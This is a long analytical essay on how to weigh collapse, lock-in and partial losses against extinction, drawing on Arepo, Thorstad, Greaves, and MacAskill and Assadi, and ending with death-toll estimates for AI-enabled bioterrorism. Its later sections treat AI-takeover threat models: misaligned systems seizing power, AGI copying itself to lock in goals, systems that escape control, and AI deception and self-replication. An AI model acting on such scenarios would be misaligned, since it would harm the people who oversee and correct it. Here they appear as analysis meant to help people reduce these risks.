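Arepo's decay model counts past collapses, so a civilisation's prospects can change after each one. Each civilisation tends to use the resources that are easiest to reach and leave poorer ones for the next. Arepo very roughly estimates that phosphorus, which crops need to grow, might last for 2 to 14 civilisations. But a society that remembered a collapse might handle dangerous technology more carefully, so the first rebuilt civilisation could conceivably have better prospects than ours.

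How quickly prospects decline affects which preparations are worthwhile. If they fall quickly because resources run out, humanity is limited by its number of attempts rather than by time, and saving reusable resources may do more good than speeding up recovery. A nuclear war that destroyed those resources would then be worse than a pandemic with the same death toll. If prospects fall slowly but each attempt is unlikely to succeed, mild damage that lasts through many attempts matters more. Arepo's tentative examples include residual climate change and long-lived radioactive material. In both cases, the severity of a collapse depends on much besides the number of deaths.

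Civilisations don't inevitably run down in such models. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) simulates a scenario in which resource depletion and rebuilding interact to produce repeated collapse and recovery. The cycles are possible because of the assumed recovery of a relatively high share of planetary resources after each collapse. Arepo expects the opposite for fossil fuels and phosphorus.

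The perils-focused model divides the time of perils into years of technological progress, so it can also represent setbacks much smaller than a collapse. Arepo illustrates it with an economic depression that sets civilisation back ten years:

1. If the risk of a collapse is 0.2% a year, ten extra years of danger add about 2 percentage points of risk.
2. If a collapse lowers the chance of eventual success by 20%, the depression costs 2% × 20% = 0.4% of long-term value.

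Preventing 250 such depressions would therefore be worth about as much as preventing one extinction. Arepo says these numbers are at best a rough indication.

### What the calculators give

Arepo later turned the models into two public calculators. The simple one runs in a web browser. Users enter a probability for each move between states, and it returns the chance of becoming interstellar from each state. The full version is a program with about 65 inputs, in which risks can change from year to year and after each collapse. Arepo published results from both, including results based on one set of inputs from David Denkenberger, a co-founder of ALLFED, which works on feeding people after global disasters.

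| Inputs | Chance of safety now | Cost of falling back to an industrial state | Cost of falling back to a preindustrial state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arepo, simple calculator | 52% | 48% | 56% |
| Arepo, full, pessimistic | 38% | 35% | 44% |
| Arepo, full, optimistic | 70% | 2% | 17% |
| Denkenberger, full | 62% | 9% | 27% |

The figures give the long-term loss from a collapse as a share of the loss from extinction. Arepo's pessimistic inputs describe a fragile world, such as one where depleted energy sources leave the economy vulnerable to a single large shock. The optimistic inputs assume rebuilding would be fairly easy, at least the first time. Arepo's best guess is closer to the pessimistic case.

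The full calculator also gives the long-term value of saving one life today as a share of the cost of extinction. The share is 4.7 in a trillion on the pessimistic inputs, 1.4 in a trillion on Denkenberger's and 0.2 in a trillion on the optimistic ones. If lives saved in a catastrophe were worth the same, saving a billion of them would preserve 0.47%, 0.14% or 0.02% of the future's value. The break-even figure of 0.2% for the programme that halved a toll of 2 billion falls inside that range. Weighting each life by the inverse of the population, as Grilo does, would raise all three percentages somewhat. The calculators therefore don't show whether that programme or the one against extinction does more for the long-term future.

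### How much harder a second attempt would be

A simpler version of the argument appears in Arepo's *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* (2025), which takes its title from the idea that each civilisation picks the lowest-hanging fruit. If the annual risk of collapse is q and the time of perils has N years left to run, the chance of getting through without a collapse is

(1 − q)^N.

Each collapse multiplies the length of the next time of perils by a factor that Arepo calls friction. If the risk is 0.1% a year and the present time of perils lasts 120 years, of which 80 have passed since 1945, the present civilisation has a 96% chance of getting through the remaining 40 years. If friction is 16, the next civilisation's time of perils lasts 1,920 years, and its chance of getting through is 15%. Arepo concludes that a collapse could be about 84% as bad as extinction.

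This compares only the chance that each civilisation succeeds on its own attempt. But the formula describes collapses that people survive, so a third or fourth civilisation might succeed even if the second fails. The last column below includes every later attempt, on the generous assumption that survivors always recover and never die out. The calculation extends Arepo's, using the same 0.1% risk and 120 years.

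| Friction | Second civilisation's chance on its own attempt | Cost of a collapse, own attempt only | Cost counting all later attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 8% | 0% |
| 1.4 | 84% | 12% | Less than 0.1% |
| 4 | 62% | 36% | 32% |
| 16 | 15% | 85% | 85% |

(Arepo's 84% comes from rounded figures.) With a friction of 1.4, humanity gets several good chances and almost certainly succeeds with one of them. With a friction of 4 or more, later attempts soon become hopeless. A collapse could therefore do almost no long-term harm or be nearly as bad as extinction, depending on the friction, which Arepo says is hard to estimate even to within orders of magnitude.

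Carl Shulman and Luisa Rodriguez have suggested informally that later civilisations might have an easier time because today's cities would leave so much refined material behind. Arepo thinks this benefit would be small and brief. Much of the metal might corrode within 500 years, and if people recycled a stock every ten years and lost 5% each time, half would be gone after about 130 years. This argument is good for a fourth or fifth civilisation but weaker for survivors who rebuild within a century or two.

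In a comment on the essay, Michael Dickens pointed out that scarce resources might mainly make it harder to regain today's technology, and that progress could then be as easy as before. In the small chain, scarcity would then lower r rather than k. Arepo agreed that the fruit-picking story fits this reading. Dickens also disputed the conclusion that longtermists should treat non-extinction catastrophes as almost as urgent as extinction, arguing that this depends entirely on the numbers.

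### Guesses as inputs

Arepo acknowledges that the inputs are guesses. The 120-year time of perils is double Elon Musk's estimate of how long a Mars colony will take, and a longer figure, 360 years, comes from a poll of five people. Arepo's highest annual risk, 1.6%, starts from President Kennedy's remark about the odds of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis and from assumptions about how other officers might have acted in two Cold War near misses.

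Arepo answers that funders already rely on numbers like these without writing them down. A funder who spends only on preventing extinction, for the sake of the long-term future, is assuming that smaller catastrophes have little effect on the chance of safety or are much harder to prevent. That is right, and it is a good reason to state the assumption, but it is not a reason to trust any particular output.

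Uncertainty tends to raise the weight of a collapse for people who think recovery is likely. Someone who gives an 80% chance to a loss of 2% and a 20% chance to a loss of 44% should use an expected loss of about 10%, five times the figure they think most likely. Uncertainty also raises the weight of reducing deaths, but only if a lower death toll improves recovery in the pessimistic cases.

### AI before a second cycle

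A more serious objection for AI risk work is that AI may determine the future before any second cycle begins. Arepo accepts that the fruit-picking argument is irrelevant if AI that matches people across most tasks arrives within little more than a decade, would cause extinction if it went wrong, and would solve humanity's other problems if it went well. But any of these assumptions could be false. AI might cause a collapse rather than extinction, for instance by triggering a nuclear launch or shutting down communications, and a world with well-behaved AI might still face most of its old dangers.

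When Dickens asked for explicit modelling, Arepo replied with a rough calculation. If the risk of a non-extinction catastrophe is 1% to 2% a year for the next 10 to 20 years, the total risk is 10% to 33%, though Arepo gives 20% to 35%. If such a catastrophe lowers the chance of a flourishing future by a tenth, the expected loss is 1% to 3.3% of long-term value. For comparison, Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 10%. With an annual risk of 0.1%, which Arepo also considers, the expected loss over 15 years would be about 0.15%.

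The severity of nuclear wars and pandemics therefore counts for less if powerful AI arrives early, because they have less time to happen first. Early arrival has less effect on the cost of a collapse that comes before AI, since the survivors would probably develop AI eventually and face the same danger. Arepo leaves open whether a civilisation that had built safe AI once could expect to do so again.

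The effect is different if AI causes the collapse. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a recoverable collapse could coexist with another existential outcome, such as permanent disempowerment. Survivors might rebuild every factory while AI systems kept control of the world. Recovery would then be certain (r = 1), but humanity would have lost its own prospects (k = 0), so the collapse would destroy as much long-term value as extinction, however many people survived.

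### Another species after extinction

Extinction itself might not cost everything. In a comment on *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, a reader suggested that another intelligent species could evolve, especially if other mammals survived. Grilo has estimated that the chance of this not happening is only about 0.05%. He takes the 66 million years since the extinction of the dinosaurs, doubles it to get an average wait of 132 million years, and assumes that Earth will stay habitable for another billion:

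e^(−1000/132) ≈ 0.0005.

Arepo thinks Earth may suit intelligent life for only another 100 to 500 million years. Grilo's formula then gives a 47% chance of no successor if the window is 100 million years and 2% if it is 500 million. Other reasons for doubt are that human intelligence may have been an evolutionary accident and that fossil fuels might not build up again in time. A successor would help most if humans died out suddenly and left a liveable planet, rather than running short of resources the successor would also need.

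The possibility of a successor makes extinction less bad, but it raises the weight of a collapse relative to extinction only if the rebuilt civilisation has worse prospects than ours, and even then only modestly. Suppose the chance of a successor reaching safety after extinction is 20% of our chance today, and survivors who fail to recover die out and leave a successor the same chance. If a rebuilt civilisation has the same prospects as ours, the costs of collapse and extinction both fall by a fifth, so a collapse is still 10% as bad as extinction. If it has 80% of our prospects, a collapse costs 26% of long-term value and extinction costs 80%, so a collapse is about 33% as bad as extinction, up from 28% without a possible successor.

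A successor species is less relevant to extinction caused by AI, because the outcome would depend more on the kind of AI civilisation that Shulman described.

### Thorstad on continuing risk

The continuing risk that shortens humanity's expected future in *High risk, low reward* also limits the value of surviving any one danger. In Thorstad's simplest model, if each century has value v and extinction risk d, the expected future is worth W = v(1 − d)/d. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f adds f × d to the chance of surviving it, and survival is worth this century plus the future after it:

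gain = f × d × (v + W) = f × d × v/d = f × v.

If the risk stays the same every century, eliminating this century's risk is worth no more than one century of human life, however high the risk is. The gain can be much larger if the danger soon ends. Suppose the risk is 20% a century during the time of perils and 0.1% a century afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries of human life if the perils last for two centuries, 2.8 if they last for ten, and only 0.4 if they last for twenty.

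Thorstad sets non-extinction catastrophes aside, but the same reasoning applies to them. If dangers continue and a rebuilt civilisation has the same prospects as ours, V is lower, so the losses from a collapse and from extinction are both smaller, and the ratio between them is still 1 − r. The lives lost in the disaster itself then count for more relative to the future. This favours reducing severity over work that saves few people now but slightly lowers the chance of extinction.

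A delay also reduces the chance of reaching safety by a larger proportion when continuing risk is higher. Suppose a collapse adds three centuries to the time of perils and humanity certainly recovers. If the risk of extinction is 2% a century, the delay lowers the chance of safety by 1 − 0.98^3, or about 6%. If the risk is 20% a century, the reduction is 1 − 0.8^3, or about 49%. High continuing risk therefore makes a long setback count for more relative to extinction, though it also lowers the value of the future that both put at stake.

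Later work makes Thorstad's model more realistic but still leaves out collapse. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report by Muñoz Morán for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, allows risk to vary from year to year and value to grow in several ways. It also varies how long a measure keeps working, from one year to 2,000 in its main cases. But each year can end only in survival or extinction, and nothing of value follows extinction. The report's treatment of duration would still be useful in a model of collapse. A food reserve that spoils after five years helps only if disaster strikes within that time, while durable copies of technical manuals might help survivors after more than one collapse.

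## Lasting losses that are less than total

A catastrophe can destroy much of the value of humanity's future without causing a collapse or killing many people. To compare it with a war or a pandemic, we have to measure severity by the share of that value each one destroys.

### Existential catastrophe as a matter of degree

Greaves prefers to define an existential catastrophe as one that permanently removes a large part of the expected value of humanity's future. On this definition, immediate and painless extinction is a loss of 100%, and a future worse than extinction, such as one full of misery, is a loss of more than 100%.

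Most writers, including Bostrom, speak of lost potential instead. Greaves objects that if potential means the best future that is still possible, almost nothing destroys it. She imagines a global dictatorship that will probably last until humanity dies out, though its opponents have about a 1% chance of overthrowing it. The best future is still possible, but humanity has lost nearly all its chance of reaching it.

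A small formula shows how such losses vary. Let d be the value of a future under the regime, as a share of what humanity could expect before the takeover. Let h be the chance that the regime falls and humanity regains its earlier prospects. Ignoring the time lost, humanity keeps

h + (1 − h) × d.

The 1% comes from Greaves's example, and the other inputs are invented.

| Value under the regime (d) | Chance that it falls (h) | Share of the future lost |
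|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 99% |
| 0% | 30% | 70% |
| 40% | 1% | 59% |
| 60% | 1% | 40% |
| −50% (worse than extinction) | 1% | 149% |

Greaves leaves the threshold for "a large part" vague and suggests that 90% or 50% would be reasonable. At 50%, every row except the fourth describes an existential catastrophe. At 90%, only the first and last do. This causes the same problem as a threshold for deaths, since with a 50% threshold, cutting a loss from 49% to 10% would count for nothing. Anyone who accepts the reasoning behind Greaves's definition has grounds to count the whole loss, whether or not it meets the threshold.

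Some of these losses could go unnoticed. In another of Greaves's cases, a resistance movement hopes to bring down a dictatorship, but the rulers have already used AI to make their power permanent, and only they know it. Greaves thinks the catastrophe happened at the takeover, and that discovering the truth later would not be a second catastrophe. Her definition therefore depends on what an event causes, not on what it is evidence of. People who wait for proof that a regime is permanent before resisting it may be too late.

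### Maxipok and what it leaves out

Maxipok gives no credit for improving a future that already avoids existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, show what this omits by splitting the expected gain from an action into two parts:

gain = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

- x is the action, and b is a baseline in which people waste the same time or money.
- Px and Pb are the probabilities of avoiding existential catastrophe under the action and the baseline.
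- Kx and Kb are the expected values of the future under each, provided that no existential catastrophe occurs.

Futures after an existential catastrophe count as having zero value. MacAskill and Assadi call (Px − Pb)Kb existential impact, the gain from making such a catastrophe less likely. They call Px(Kx − Kb) trajectory impact, the gain from improving the futures that avoid one.

In their main example, small terrorist groups have become able to kill everyone with advanced bioweapons, and governments are deciding whether to form a strong world government. Doing so would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also entrench authoritarian control and reduce moral and cultural diversity, which would lower the value of civilisation at all later times by 5%. Setting Kb at 1 gives:

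- existential impact: (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01;
- trajectory impact: 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05;
- total: −0.04.

The world government would reduce the future's value by 4%, yet a follower of maxipok would have to support it. Someone who counted only expected deaths would also have to support it, because removing a 1% risk of extinction saves 80 million lives in expectation in a world of 8 billion.

This conclusion holds only if the danger is brief. If the same 1% risk returned every century and the world government removed it permanently, the two options would be about equal after five centuries, since 0.99^5 is roughly 0.95. If the danger lasted longer than that, the world government would be the better choice even on MacAskill and Assadi's accounting. But one plausible set of numbers is enough to show that lowering existential risk can make the expected future worse.

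### The claim that futures are all or nothing

Following Maxipok would rarely be a mistake if every future that avoided existential catastrophe were about equally good, because Kx would then be almost the same as Kb. The premise that would guarantee this, which MacAskill and Assadi call "Dichotomy", is that the difference human-originating life makes to the value of the universe will almost certainly be either near zero or near some very high figure, and that no action can produce much in between. They attribute the idea to Bostrom, who wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide sharply into very good and very bad ones.

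Even then, the good futures would have to be extremely similar in value. The programme against extinction described earlier lowers the risk by 1 in 10,000, and work that made good futures 0.01% better would do about as much for long-term value. Such small differences matter more when existential risk is harder to reduce.

Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would end up on nearly the best path. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures anything that comes close enough. A society good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might in time achieve 90%.

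They reply with the case of an immortal dictator, who might learn what is morally good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. More ordinary societies could also fail to work out what is good, or earlier decisions could stop them from acting on it. Cultural evolution might push societies in one direction, but advanced societies could understand that pressure and cooperate to resist it.

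A more interesting version of the convergence argument relies on wealth. Suppose a person's preferences fit

U = f(x) + g(y),

where x is spending on themselves and y is spending on moral goals. Each extra unit of personal spending adds less than the one before, while moral spending keeps adding about the same amount. If f(x) = 100 ln x and g(y) = y, the person spends the first 100 units on themselves and everything else on moral goals. That is half of a fortune of 200 units and 99.99% of a fortune of a million. In a rich enough future, even people with weak moral preferences would therefore devote nearly everything to them.

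MacAskill and Assadi answer that the remaining preferences might have little to do with what is good. Someone could want to collect star systems as others collect stamps. Many people could each want to be the richest person alive, and no amount of wealth would satisfy them all. People who spent their fortunes on moral goals might be wrong about morality and build endless temples to a favoured god. The argument is a reason to expect very rich people to pursue goals that can absorb unlimited resources, but not to expect those goals to be the right ones.

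Dichotomy could also hold if value has a ceiling. MacAskill and Assadi consider a version of the total view in which value is a function, such as the hyperbolic tangent, that rises with total wellbeing but levels off. That function reaches 96% of its maximum at 2 units of wellbeing and 99.5% at 3, so making a good civilisation 50% larger adds little value. The idea has intuitive support. Few of us would trade a future in which 100 billion people live in freedom and great happiness on a restored Earth for a 0.1% chance of a better future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

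But the ceiling has to fall within a convenient range, low enough for most surviving civilisations to come near it and high enough that the present world hasn't already done so. The value of an act today would also depend on how much wellbeing there was in ancient societies or on distant planets, which seems irrelevant.

A ceiling on goodness is plausible, but it is hard to believe that a vast world of torment would be barely worse if it were ten times as large. If goodness levels off and badness doesn't, the value of futures could vary widely below zero, and making the bad ones less bad could be the most valuable work available. MacAskill and Assadi put the number of accessible star systems at about 10^22. If badness doesn't level off, even a tiny chance of suffering on that scale could outweigh all the good humanity might achieve. Survival itself would then be bad in expectation, a conclusion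 that cannot be used to defend maxipok.

The remaining defence is that the best use of resources may be far better than nearly any other. If ordinary good uses were worth less than a thousandth as much, a civilisation that missed the best one would achieve almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi warn that this claim should be judged by how good the likely uses are, not by the fact that almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless. Car makers still produce cars, even though almost no possible arrangements of matter are cars.

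The evidence from human experience is mixed. In one preliminary survey, over half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and there are signs that pleasure behaves similarly. People's choices between gambles also suggest that they don't think the best possible experiences are a thousand times better than the best they have had. However, people didn't evolve to be happy, so other minds might be capable of much more. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, which seems right, since the question covers every possible mind and the evidence comes from human ones.

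### Divided resources and uncertainty

Even if one use of resources is vastly better than the rest, the future could achieve only part of its potential value, because different groups may control different parts of it. If groups that use resources in the best way hold 30% of the settled star systems and the others produce almost nothing of value, the future will be worth about 30% of the maximum. Raising that share to 31% would add about 1% of the maximum without preventing any existential catastrophe. If some groups produce suffering, the total could be lower or even negative.

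One reader objected that if space were divided among a vast number of groups, differences in their values would average out. The average would then be hard to change, and surviving until the division would matter most. That follows if the groups' values are scattered at random, but if they reflect who held power when settlement began, changing the balance of power beforehand would change the average however many groups there were.

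MacAskill and Assadi's other general argument is that someone unsure whether futures are all or nothing should average over the possibilities, and the average will include many futures of middling value. But the averaging is less simple if the stakes are much higher when Dichotomy is true. Suppose a person thinks there is a 90% chance that the best uses of resources are 10 times as good as ordinary ones, and a 10% chance that they are 1,000 times as good. The expected ratio is 109, and 100 of that comes from the less likely view.

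They reply that this reasoning has no natural stopping point. A 1% credence in a ratio of 100,000 would contribute 1,000, and a 0.01% credence in a ratio of 10 billion would contribute a million. The most extreme theory would always determine the result, which suggests that something is wrong with comparing theories this way. The reply weakens the case for Dichotomy but doesn't establish how much trajectory work is worth. Someone who is 70% confident in Dichotomy should probably still value that work at about 30% of its value if Dichotomy were false, and then compare it with the alternatives.

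The comparison depends heavily on how good survival is likely to be. MacAskill (2025), in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, treats the value of the future as S × F, where S is the chance of surviving this century and F is the value of the future if we do, as a share of the best feasible one. He counts permanent disempowerment by valueless AI as a failure to survive, even if humans live on. With illustrative figures of S = 80% and F = 10%, the future is worth 8% of the maximum:

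- Raising S to 100% brings it to 10%, a gain of 2 points.
- Raising F to 100% brings it to 80%, a gain of 72 points.

The second gain is 36 times as large, and raising F from 10% to 12.5% would match the first. But if F were 80%, the two gains would be equal, so MacAskill's conclusion relies on his view that a typical surviving future would fall far short of the best. Even if the gap is large, people may not know how to close it. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, he regards doubts about whether such work can succeed as the strongest argument against his position.

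### Whether partial losses last

A defender of maxipok could accept that some futures are better than others and still doubt that anyone can affect which one occurs. Hutchinson has a strong intuition that the effects of most actions fade within years or centuries, whereas extinction is permanent. Past dictatorships have ended when the dictator died, and new technology has repeatedly upset the balance of power.

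The total harm from a partial loss depends heavily on how long it lasts. Suppose the future will last a million years and the harm done by the world government has a 1% chance of ending each century. The harm would last about 100 centuries on average, or 1% of the whole period. If it reduced value by 5% while it lasted, the future would lose 0.05% of its total value. That is far less than the 1% gained by removing the risk of extinction, so the world government would be well worth having.

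MacAskill and Assadi point out that this kind of scepticism doesn't quite support maxipok. If only the end of civilisation has lasting effects, the aim should be to keep some civilisation of human origin going. On that view, an AI takeover might not matter much, because it could leave the kind of AI civilisation Shulman described.

Their main reply is that a lock-in, after which values, institutions or the distribution of power become effectively permanent, is at least as likely this century as extinction. They describe two ways it could happen, both involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can. In the first, rulers order AGI systems to enforce a constitution. These systems could copy themselves exactly, keep backups in many places and check their goals against the original version, so they would not die and their goals would not change.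 In the second, different groups settle different star systems. If the distances between stars make defence much easier than attack, each group could indefinitely hold what it first claimed.

Short-lived power could have permanent effects. A dictator might hold power for 10 years, use that time to secure 20 more, and have AGI before those 20 years ended.

Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds the first immortal people and the design of new kinds of beings to the list of possible mechanisms. MacAskill says there that he is not very confident that any of them will occur, but that they are likely enough to justify work on them. In his reply to Hutchinson, he put the chance of an event by 2100 that stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars at under 1%. He put the chance of an event that meaningfully changes the long-term value of civilisation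 at over 50%, or somewhat less if the effect has to be predictable. These are one person's guesses, but his reasoning holds even if the true value of the second probability is a tenth of his estimate.

Early control may not last forever. The economist Robin Hanson notes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that a power which dominated Earth would still face competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. That would end the lock-in, though only after long enough for most practical purposes. Hutchinson suggests that later and faster space probes might overtake the first ones, so the earliest settlers would not necessarily determine who controls distant stars.

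Vasco Grilo made a sharper objection in a comment on her post. A change can be permanent even if no one person's contribution to it has a permanent effect. Suppose the European Union's ban on battery cages for hens lasts forever. If the ban would have come anyway, extra campaigning may have brought it forward by only 3 to 10 years. Similarly, someone who helps write good rules for the first AGI systems has a lasting effect only if the rules would otherwise have stayed worse. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* accepts a similar standard, which requires an effect to depend on the path history takes, last about as long as extinction would, and be predictable.

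Work against extinction has to meet that standard too. As in Thorstad's model, its long-term effect is enormous only if extinction risk later becomes very low. Ben Millwood, another commenter, noted that people who expect this usually cite space settlement as the reason. But settlers would take their ideas and social structures with them, and those might then become as hard to destroy as the species. Someone could still believe that only survival will last, but they would need a separate argument for it.

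### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Cotton-Barratt objected to MacAskill and Assadi's whole approach in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thinks it makes no sense to call maxipok false, because it is only a rule of thumb. In his view, the right test is how often it gives good answers compared with other rules the same people might follow.

MacAskill and Assadi's precise version is the much more demanding claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long term, any action close to the best overall is also close to the best at reducing existential risk. Cotton-Barratt argued that only an implausibly strong form of Dichotomy could support this. He finds a weaker form more attractive, in which most predictable lock-ins that move humanity away from the best outcomes would leave the future less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. Each of these lock-ins would then be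 an existential catastrophe, so preventing it would already be part of following maxipok.

He also complained, fairly, that MacAskill and Assadi suggest other things to work on without showing that these would do more good. In the world-government example they stipulate a 5% loss, but a real government would have to estimate it, and its officials could convince themselves of almost any figure. Another reader added that maxipok makes cooperation easier, since the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but would struggle to agree on which values should shape it. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* concedes that the case for improving surviving futures "stands or falls" with how compelling the concrete actions are.

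Maxipok holds up reasonably well in this exchange as a way of choosing a career or a cause, but it is a poor guide to severity because it gives no weight to the difference between losing 5% of the future and losing 40%. If Cotton-Barratt's weaker version of Dichotomy is true, such partial losses would be uncommon, but he allows for exceptions, such as a universe split evenly between a civilisation that uses its resources well and one that doesn't.

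### An AI takeover with human survivors

In an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power from humans. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a superintelligent AI that creates a nearly worthless future but conserves *Homo sapiens*, much as people conserve giant pandas. In his reply to Hutchinson, MacAskill argues that even a weak motive, such as curiosity or an earlier promise, could be enough for an AI to do this, because supporting all of present civilisation takes only about one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources. He also thinks that in most such scenarios people in general would feel fine about losing control.

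The same figure suggests that survival alone might preserve very little long-term value. If value depends on how resources are used, and the AI systems waste everything else, then a contented human population living on its tiny allowance would preserve about one part in 10 trillion of the value the solar system could have supported. Having 8 billion survivors instead of 1 billion would hardly change the total, though it would matter enormously to the people concerned.

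Reducing the severity of a takeover therefore means improving what happens to the other resources. MacAskill and Assadi's formula has no term for this, because it values every future after an existential catastrophe at zero. Let Lx and Lb be the expected values of those futures under the action and the baseline. The gain from an action then becomes

(Px − Pb)(Kb − Lb) + Px(Kx − Kb) + (1 − Px)(Lx − Lb).

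The last term is the gain from making an existential catastrophe less bad. Suppose the chance of takeover is 10%, which is Ord's figure for existential catastrophe from AI. If an agreement or a feature of the systems' design let humans keep 1% of the resources they would otherwise have controlled, and they used them equally well, L would rise from about zero to 1% of K. The gain would be 0.1 × 1% = 0.1% of the value of a future without a takeover, about ten times the gain from the earlier programme against extinction. This is only an estimate of what such a concession would be worth, because nobody knows how to secure one from systems that have escaped control.

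The AI systems' own values could matter even more. Greaves argues that replacing humans with another kind of being need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, if the new beings are intelligent and sentient. Even AI systems that felt nothing might create many other beings with good lives. A takeover that led to a future worth 60% of the human one would fall short of both of her suggested thresholds, however many humans died, while one that killed nobody but led to a worthless future would exceed both.

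Fewer deaths could change the long-term result if survivors had a real chance of regaining control. If a future under the AI systems is worth nothing, an extra billion survivors would have to raise that chance by 0.2 percentage points to reach the earlier break-even figure. An increase that large is conceivable early in a takeover, when the AI systems might still depend on people to run power stations and chip factories. Once the systems no longer need human workers and can watch everyone, extra survivors would help very little.

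### Permanent rule by a small group

A few people could also use AI to take power permanently. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* gives a reason to expect power to become concentrated after AGI: human labour would soon be worthless, and whoever could spend the most on running AI systems would have the most cognitive ability. Rose Hadshar told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that she worries most about society losing its ability to understand what is happening, because events move too fast or powerful people deliberately create confusion. A takeover of this kind could resemble Greaves's secret lock-in, with few deaths and no obvious moment to resist.

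The value of a future after a takeover by people would depend on the rulers. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that Dichotomy looks implausible because a future under one stable dictator could be anything from nearly the best possible to nearly the worst. Hutchinson notes that people's goals usually make it useful to keep other people alive, so a takeover by people is less likely than an AI takeover to end in extinction.

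Under the formula for a dictatorship, h + (1 − h)d, the loss is smaller if the regime is more likely to fall (h) or if life under it is better (d). If life under the regime is worth 40% of what humanity could otherwise expect and the regime has a 1% chance of falling, humanity keeps 40.6%. Raising the chance of falling to 11% would increase this to 46.6%, while improving life under the regime from 40% to 50% would increase it to 50.5%. These gains of 6 and 10 percentage points are far larger than the break-even figure of 0.2%, but the inputs are invented and a ruling group would resist both changes.

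Some measures would have to be adopted before anyone took power. MacAskill and Assadi propose clauses that make major laws and treaties lapse unless governments renew them, a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and institutions for governing AGI that no single country or company dominates. If these measures even partly survived a takeover, they might keep some decisions open or force the rulers to share control. A larger ruling group with varied values would also be less likely to settle on a terrible outcome, though perhaps less likely to settle on an excellent one too.

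Saving lives would affect the long-term result mainly by changing h, and who was saved might matter more than how many. A purge that killed a few thousand judges, officers and journalists could do more to make a regime permanent than a famine that killed millions of people who had no means of opposing the regime. A bloodless coup might be even worse if it gave nobody a reason to fight back before the rulers had AI systems to enforce their orders.

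## How deadly an AI catastrophe would be

Making a catastrophe less deadly can save many lives only if death tolls between almost nobody and everybody are fairly likely. How likely they are depends on the kind of catastrophe. People might misuse AI, for example to start a pandemic or shut down a power grid. AI systems might also try to gain power, and either fail or take over. Researchers have made fairly careful estimates of the toll of a pandemic started with AI help, but almost none of the toll of a failed attempt by AI to gain power. Their estimates for a successful takeover range from humanity probably surviving to near-certain extinction.

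### Misuse by people

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates the danger from "lone wolves", individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus and cause an epidemic. The model combines the number of people able to do this, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack spreads, and the deaths that would follow. Righetti then supposes that AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to produce a virus as complex as influenza, and helps attackers write plans that an expert panel would judge satisfactory.

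| | Without this AI help | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a lone-wolf epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Deaths if an attack spreads | 2.5 million (0.1 to 10 million) | 2.5 million (0.1 to 10 million) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Expected deaths per year, reviewers' median | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

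The brackets show 90% ranges. The reviewers were six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters. If AI also helped attackers find new viruses that could cause epidemics, Righetti's estimate would rise to 50,000 deaths a year.

The 14,000 figure is the median of many simulations, and the average is higher. The worst 5% of simulations each give at least 305,000 deaths a year, so the average would be above 15,000 even if the rest gave zero. The inputs are informed judgements, because an epidemic of this kind has no precedent. They draw on past terrorism cases, comparisons with other rare events, a forecasting survey and interviews.

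Even 10 million deaths, the top of Righetti's range, would leave more than 99.8% of humanity alive. The bottom of the range is 100,000 deaths, a hundred times fewer, so vaccines, protective equipment and early detection could greatly reduce the death toll.

A larger panel gave a similar estimate of the risk. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* collected forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if large language models reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The forecasts were for 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The higher figure implies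 at least 1,500 expected deaths a year, but the forecasts don't show how far the toll might exceed 100,000.

Older forecasts, which weren't specifically about AI, do compare very large pandemics with extinction. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 0.8% chance of a catastrophe in which engineered pathogens kill at least a tenth of humanity, and a 0.01% chance of extinction from them. Biorisk experts gave 3% and 1%. Dividing one median by another is crude, but it suggests that superforecasters expected about one such catastrophe in 80 to end in extinction, while the experts expected one in three.

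*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covered a much wider set of dangers. It surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 AI risks over the following five years. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations and governments took no new measures. Among the top five risks listed in the abstract, dangerous capabilities had the highest chance, at 21.5%. This category includes deception, weapons design and AI systems that spread copies of themselves. The chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks stayed above 10% even with practical safeguards.

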